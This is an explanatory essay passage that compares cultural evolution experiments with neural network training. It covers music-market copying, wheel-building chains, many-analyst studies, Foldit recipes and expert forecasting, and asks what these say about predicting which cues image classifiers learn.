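A simple model shows how copying can magnify chance. Suppose two equally good songs start with one imaginary download each, and each new listener picks a song with probability equal to its share of downloads so far. In the long run, song A's share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%. If the first listener chooses A, A has a 75% chance of ending up ahead. If four of the first five do, the chance is 89%. If listeners instead chose at random without seeing the counts, both songs would end up close to 50%.

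Something similar can happen in a network, although nobody is copying anybody. In the two-layer linear network that Saxe and his co-authors analyzed, a learned association grows in proportion to its current strength. Suppose that sky and wings both indicate "airplane" perfectly, that v_i is cue i's contribution to the score, that a_i is its amplitude and that the correct score is 1. If the weights in the two layers start out equal, then

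dv_i/dt = 2a_i v_i (1 − v_sky − v_wings).

When the amplitudes are equal, the ratio of the two contributions never changes, so the random starting weights determine each feature's share of the final score. If they give sky a contribution of 0.002 and wings 0.001, sky will provide two-thirds of the score.

But if sky has twice the amplitude of wings, it ends up with 94% of the score even when wings started with the larger value. A small early difference therefore matters a great deal when two cues are equally available, but very little when one is clearly more available. Similarly, the best songs in the music market usually did well in every world, and the networks of Scimeca and colleagues relied on color from every random start.

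### A faster wheel

Groups sometimes find solutions that work without their members knowing why. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives an example in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. Bitter cassava root releases cyanide if people do not prepare it properly. Communities in the Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, then leave the pulp to stand for days before baking it. Boiling alone removes much of the bitterness and prevents immediate illness, but the remaining cyanide can cause harm years later, so a cook who skipped the longer procedure would probably not notice anything wrong. Henrich argues that people preserve such procedures by copying others faithfully, without understanding what each step does.

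Henrich's account in *The Secret of Our Success* shows that copying could preserve the procedure, but not how people first developed it. Earlier cooks may have understood part of it, for instance by connecting the bitter taste with sickness, and later ones may have forgotten the reason. *Cultural evolution* (2021) is another source for the general idea. It discusses a study of what hunters among the Hadza, one of the last remaining foraging populations, know about the mechanics of their bows. The study's results suggest that people can develop sophisticated technology without fully understanding how it works.

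In 2019, Maxime Derex and three colleagues reported testing the idea in a laboratory in Lille. Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a one-meter track as quickly as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could go in any of 12 positions, which gives 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements. Its speed depends on how close the weights are to the hub and on where the center of mass is. The participants were divided into 14 chains of five people. Each person had five tries, and the next person in the chain could see the last two arrangements and their speeds.

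On the last try, the average speed was 123.6 meters per hour for the first people in the chains and 145.7 for the fifth, with a maximum of about 154. Participants then looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first people in the chains got 4.60 right on average and the fifth got 4.47, compared with 3.3 for guessing, so by this measure people's understanding of the wheels had not improved.

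In another 14 chains, participants could also pass on a written theory. The wheels improved at about the same rate, but the theories changed what people tried. Those who inherited a theory about keeping the weights close to the hub mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They understood the effect of the weights' distance from the hub better than people without a theory did, but they understood the effect of the center of mass less well. *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument. Engineers could similarly overlook other features if they learned from colleagues that classifiers rely on backgrounds and then tested only backgrounds.

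### What the wheel builders understood

*Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, a paper by a team in Lyon, disputes the finding about understanding. The team noticed that participants in Lille could answer "no difference", which was never correct. Someone who assumed that the three answers were right equally often might choose it a third of the time and lose those points. The Lyon team built a similar wheel and wrote longer tests without that option. In their experiment, understanding increased along with speed.

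Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg. They tested participants on the ten pairs of wheels from Lille, without the "no difference" option, and found no relation between test scores and wheel speed. But they also rated participants' written theories from 0 to 4. These ratings rose by about 0.39 per person over the first four places in a chain, and people with better theories built faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues argue that the test was flawed because participants had practiced building wheels, not comparing them.

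The better theories do not settle the matter either, because each participant had read the previous one's theory, and a good explanation could have spread by copying, just as a good wheel could. Högberg and colleagues doubt that the design can separate social learning from causal reasoning. They point out that participants worked on a computer and often did not notice at first that a real wheel was in front of them.

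Olivier Morin, a researcher not involved in the Lille experiment, made a simpler objection in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*. He argued that imperfect understanding is still understanding, and that the participants did not try arrangements at random, because they avoided changes that would have reduced both the wheel's acceleration and its speed.

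### Payments with no pattern

A later experiment avoided the problem of measuring understanding by giving some participants nothing to understand. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, recruited 900 people for two experiments. In each one, 30 chains of five people worked under each of these conditions:

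- Participants placed weights on a simulated wheel and watched it roll.
- Participants moved four sliders without knowing about any wheel, but each setting paid what the matching wheel would have earned.
- Participants moved the same sliders, but each setting had a fixed payment that the researchers had drawn at random from the wheel's payments.

With random payments, a good setting gives no information about which other settings are good. Payments still increased along the chains, by about 1.3 pence per person in the first experiment and 1.0 pence in the second, out of a possible 40 pence per try. People sometimes found a better setting by luck, and later participants could copy it.

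Some improvement of this kind is to be expected. If every setting paid a different amount, the best of n random settings would on average beat n/(n + 1) of all settings. A chain that tried 25 random settings and always kept the best would therefore, on average, end up with one better than about 96% of the rest. Real chains had a harder task because each participant passed on only the last two settings, which were not necessarily the best.

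People who used the sliders earned about 11 pence more per try in the first experiment, and 4 pence more in the second, if their payments followed the physics of the wheel. Seeing the wheel made no further difference. Causal reasoning therefore helped, but the groups could improve without it.

The participants also had something like an inductive bias. At the start, they often put opposite weights or sliders at equal distances from the center, although only 144 of the 20,736 possible settings (0.7%) are balanced like this. In the first experiment, balanced wheels always rolled and earned an average of 22.6 pence, compared with 8.4 pence for unbalanced ones. The preference therefore gave participants an early advantage whenever payments followed the physics.

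In the second experiment, Saral and colleagues made one weight twice as heavy as the others and rewarded slow wheels instead of fast ones, so balanced settings no longer had a large advantage. People's initial preferences, like a network's, help only when they suit the problem. Someone who knew that participants preferred balance could have predicted many of the first settings they tried.

### One dataset, 29 analyses

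Experts can also reach different results from identical data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 61 analysts in 29 teams investigated whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. All the teams had the same records, which covered 2,053 players and 146,028 player-referee pairs. Each team decided for itself how to handle the many complications, such as strict referees and differences between leagues.

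The teams gave their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means that the odds of a red card are twice as high for the darkest-skinned players as for the lightest. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. If the lightest-skinned players had a 1% chance of a red card in a match, these figures would imply chances of about 0.9%, 2.9% and 1.3% for the darkest-skinned. Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency to give more red cards to dark-skinned players, and nine did not.

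The teams all had the same data, so differences in sampling did not cause their disagreement. Their results varied partly because they chose different sets of other factors to take into account, such as a player's position. The 29 analyses used 21 different combinations of these factors. The analysts' expertise and prior beliefs did not readily explain the spread, and neither did other analysts' ratings of the quality of their work.

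This resembles underspecification, but Silberzahn and colleagues had no held-out test on which all 29 analyses scored alike, so their study does not show that the answers were equally good. The analysts also chose their methods deliberately and could explain them, whereas two copies of a network can differ just because of their random seeds.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, the researchers recommend that scientists who cannot recruit many teams run every defensible analysis themselves and examine all the results. It would also make sense for an engineer to train an airplane classifier with many seeds and several reasonable settings before claiming to know what networks learn from those photographs.

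### Folding proteins for points

Foldit is an online game in which players fold models of proteins, the long molecules that carry out many of the functions of living cells. Shapes with less energy score better and are usually more realistic. Players do not need scientific training. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute reports that the top five solo players contacted for an informal survey had at most a high-school background in biochemistry.

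In 2011, Foldit players modeled a protein from a monkey virus accurately enough for scientists to determine its structure from X-ray data, after many attempts by experts had failed. Training a classifier is different because the classifier can succeed by using any of several cues, whereas the scientists were looking for one particular structure and could check the players' model against the data.

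The players' methods are a better comparison, because many methods can lead to a good score. Players can write "recipes", small programs that carry out a series of folding moves, and share them for others to use and modify. According to *Games with a scientific purpose*, 568 players wrote 5,202 recipes in three and a half months and ran them more than 150,000 times. One recipe, Blue Fuse, became more than three times as popular as any other.

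*Algorithm discovery by protein folding game players* (Khatib, Cooper and colleagues, 2011) describes a study of these recipes by researchers at the University of Washington, which runs the game. A laboratory there had meanwhile developed its own method, Fast Relax, but had not published it. The university's *Paper uncovers power of Foldit gamers strategies* (2011) describes a striking resemblance between Fast Relax and the players' recipe Blue Fuse. Both repeatedly weaken and restore the force that keeps atoms apart, which lets a crowded protein move into a better shape. When Khatib programmed Fast Relax into Foldit for a fairer comparison, Blue Fuse was more efficient, according to National Geographic's *Computer gamers develop problem-solving algorithm that beats scientists' best efforts*.

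Experts had also found nearly the same strategy. The game and the laboratory's software had a common origin, which may have made players and experts more likely to find similar methods. A member of the laboratory who knew that Fast Relax worked could reasonably have predicted that players would find something like it. Separately trained networks also tend to learn similar edge filters, and in both cases the problem makes part of the solution predictable.

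### Forecasts about human behavior

People's ability to forecast behavior varies greatly between studies. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), Milkman and colleagues tested 54 four-week programs designed to make 61,293 members of an American gym chain exercise more. About 45% of the programs significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%. The most successful one offered small rewards to people who returned after missing a workout. Independent judges failed to predict which programs would work best.

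Academic experts did much better in DellaVigna and Pope's *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018). They forecast how much effort people would put into a simple computer task under 15 conditions, which included various payments and psychological incentives. The average of their forecasts was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. An expert's academic rank and number of citations were not related to accuracy.

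The experts may have done better partly because they had more information. DellaVigna and Pope told them how people had performed under three other conditions, which served the same purpose as a trial run. The gym judges also had to distinguish between many programs, some of which probably had similar effects. Programs had at most about 1,100 members each on average, so chance would have affected the measured ranking, and even someone who knew every program's true effect would have got some of the order wrong.

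An average forecast can do better than most individual ones because individual errors partly cancel out. This follows from an identity that holds for any set of forecasts:

(average forecast − result)² = average of (forecast − result)² − variance of the forecasts.

Suppose three experts forecast 10, 20 and 36, and the result is 20. The average of their squared errors is 118.7, and the variance of their forecasts is 114.7. Their average forecast is 22, and its squared error is the difference between those two figures, 4.

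The gain from averaging forecasts depends on the experts making different mistakes. Several engineers could improve their forecasts about an airplane classifier by averaging the probabilities they gave to sky, wings and texture. But if none of them had thought of the blue padding that Lapuschkin and colleagues found, the averaged forecast would not include it either.

### How far the comparison holds

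Human groups and networks are most alike in how they select solutions. Foldit players favored recipes that reached low energies, and training favors weights that give low errors. Neither process requires anyone to understand why a solution works. When several solutions are good enough, the result may depend on which was easy to find first or which had a small early advantage.

Training calculates how each weight in a network should change to reduce the error, whereas people in a wheel chain had to try an arrangement and see what happened. The chains with random payments were closer to the evolutionary search that produced an oscillator from a radio signal. Results from such chains may therefore be a poor guide to how fast a network learns a cue or which cue it learns first.

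People also have aims of their own. In the Gothenburg experiment, the last person in each chain knew that nobody would read the final theory, and the quality of the theories dropped. Högberg and colleagues suggest that these participants were less motivated. A network's weights have no motivation, so an engineer who wants to predict them needs to know about the photographs and the training method, but not about anyone's motives.

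An outsider can ask people what they are doing and why, which engineers cannot do with an image classifier. People's answers are useful but not always reliable. Of the 56 people in Lille who inherited a written theory, 18 inherited one that the researchers classified as irrelevant to the physics of the wheel.

Forecasts can change what people do. In an experiment reported in 2008, Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity ranking of songs, so that participants saw the least popular listed as the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity partly came true, although the best songs recovered in the long run. But a prediction that a classifier will rely on sky can affect its training only if an engineer acts on it, for example by cropping the sky out of the photographs.

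In other respects, networks are much easier to study than groups. An engineer can usually repeat a training run exactly by using the same data, seed, software and hardware, and can then change one thing to see its effect. Salganik and colleagues needed thousands of people to create their separate worlds, and they could never put the same people through the same experience twice. Engineers can also read every weight in a network, though they can't immediately tell from the weights which cues the network uses.

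### What groups can tell us about networks

Conclusions that rest only on arithmetic apply to networks as well as to people. Averaging forecasts reduces error when the forecasters make different mistakes, whatever they are forecasting. Keeping the best of many attempts improves the result even if nobody understands it. A noisy ranking makes a good forecaster look worse, so engineers forecasting which of several classifiers will rely most on sky need enough test pictures to measure the differences reliably.

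The human studies also weaken the idea that networks are unpredictable only because they are so unlike us. In the music market and the wheel experiments, researchers were studying other people, and they still could not have named every hit or every fast wheel beforehand. The causes may not be the same, since listeners in the music market influenced one another through download counts and nothing similar happens when a network is trained.

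The rates in these studies do not carry over to image classifiers. Nine of 29 teams failed to find a significant effect, but that result cannot be used to estimate how many airplane classifiers would ignore the wings. The success of DellaVigna and Pope's experts also does not imply that engineers can forecast features, because those experts knew which conditions they were comparing and only had to estimate a number for each.

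Salganik and colleagues argue that even complete knowledge of the songs and the participants would not reveal which songs will become hits. But an engineer can still learn a good deal about a network from trial runs. The music market therefore suggests only that a forecast made without training runs may have to be a set of probabilities, not that a classifier's features are unpredictable in principle.
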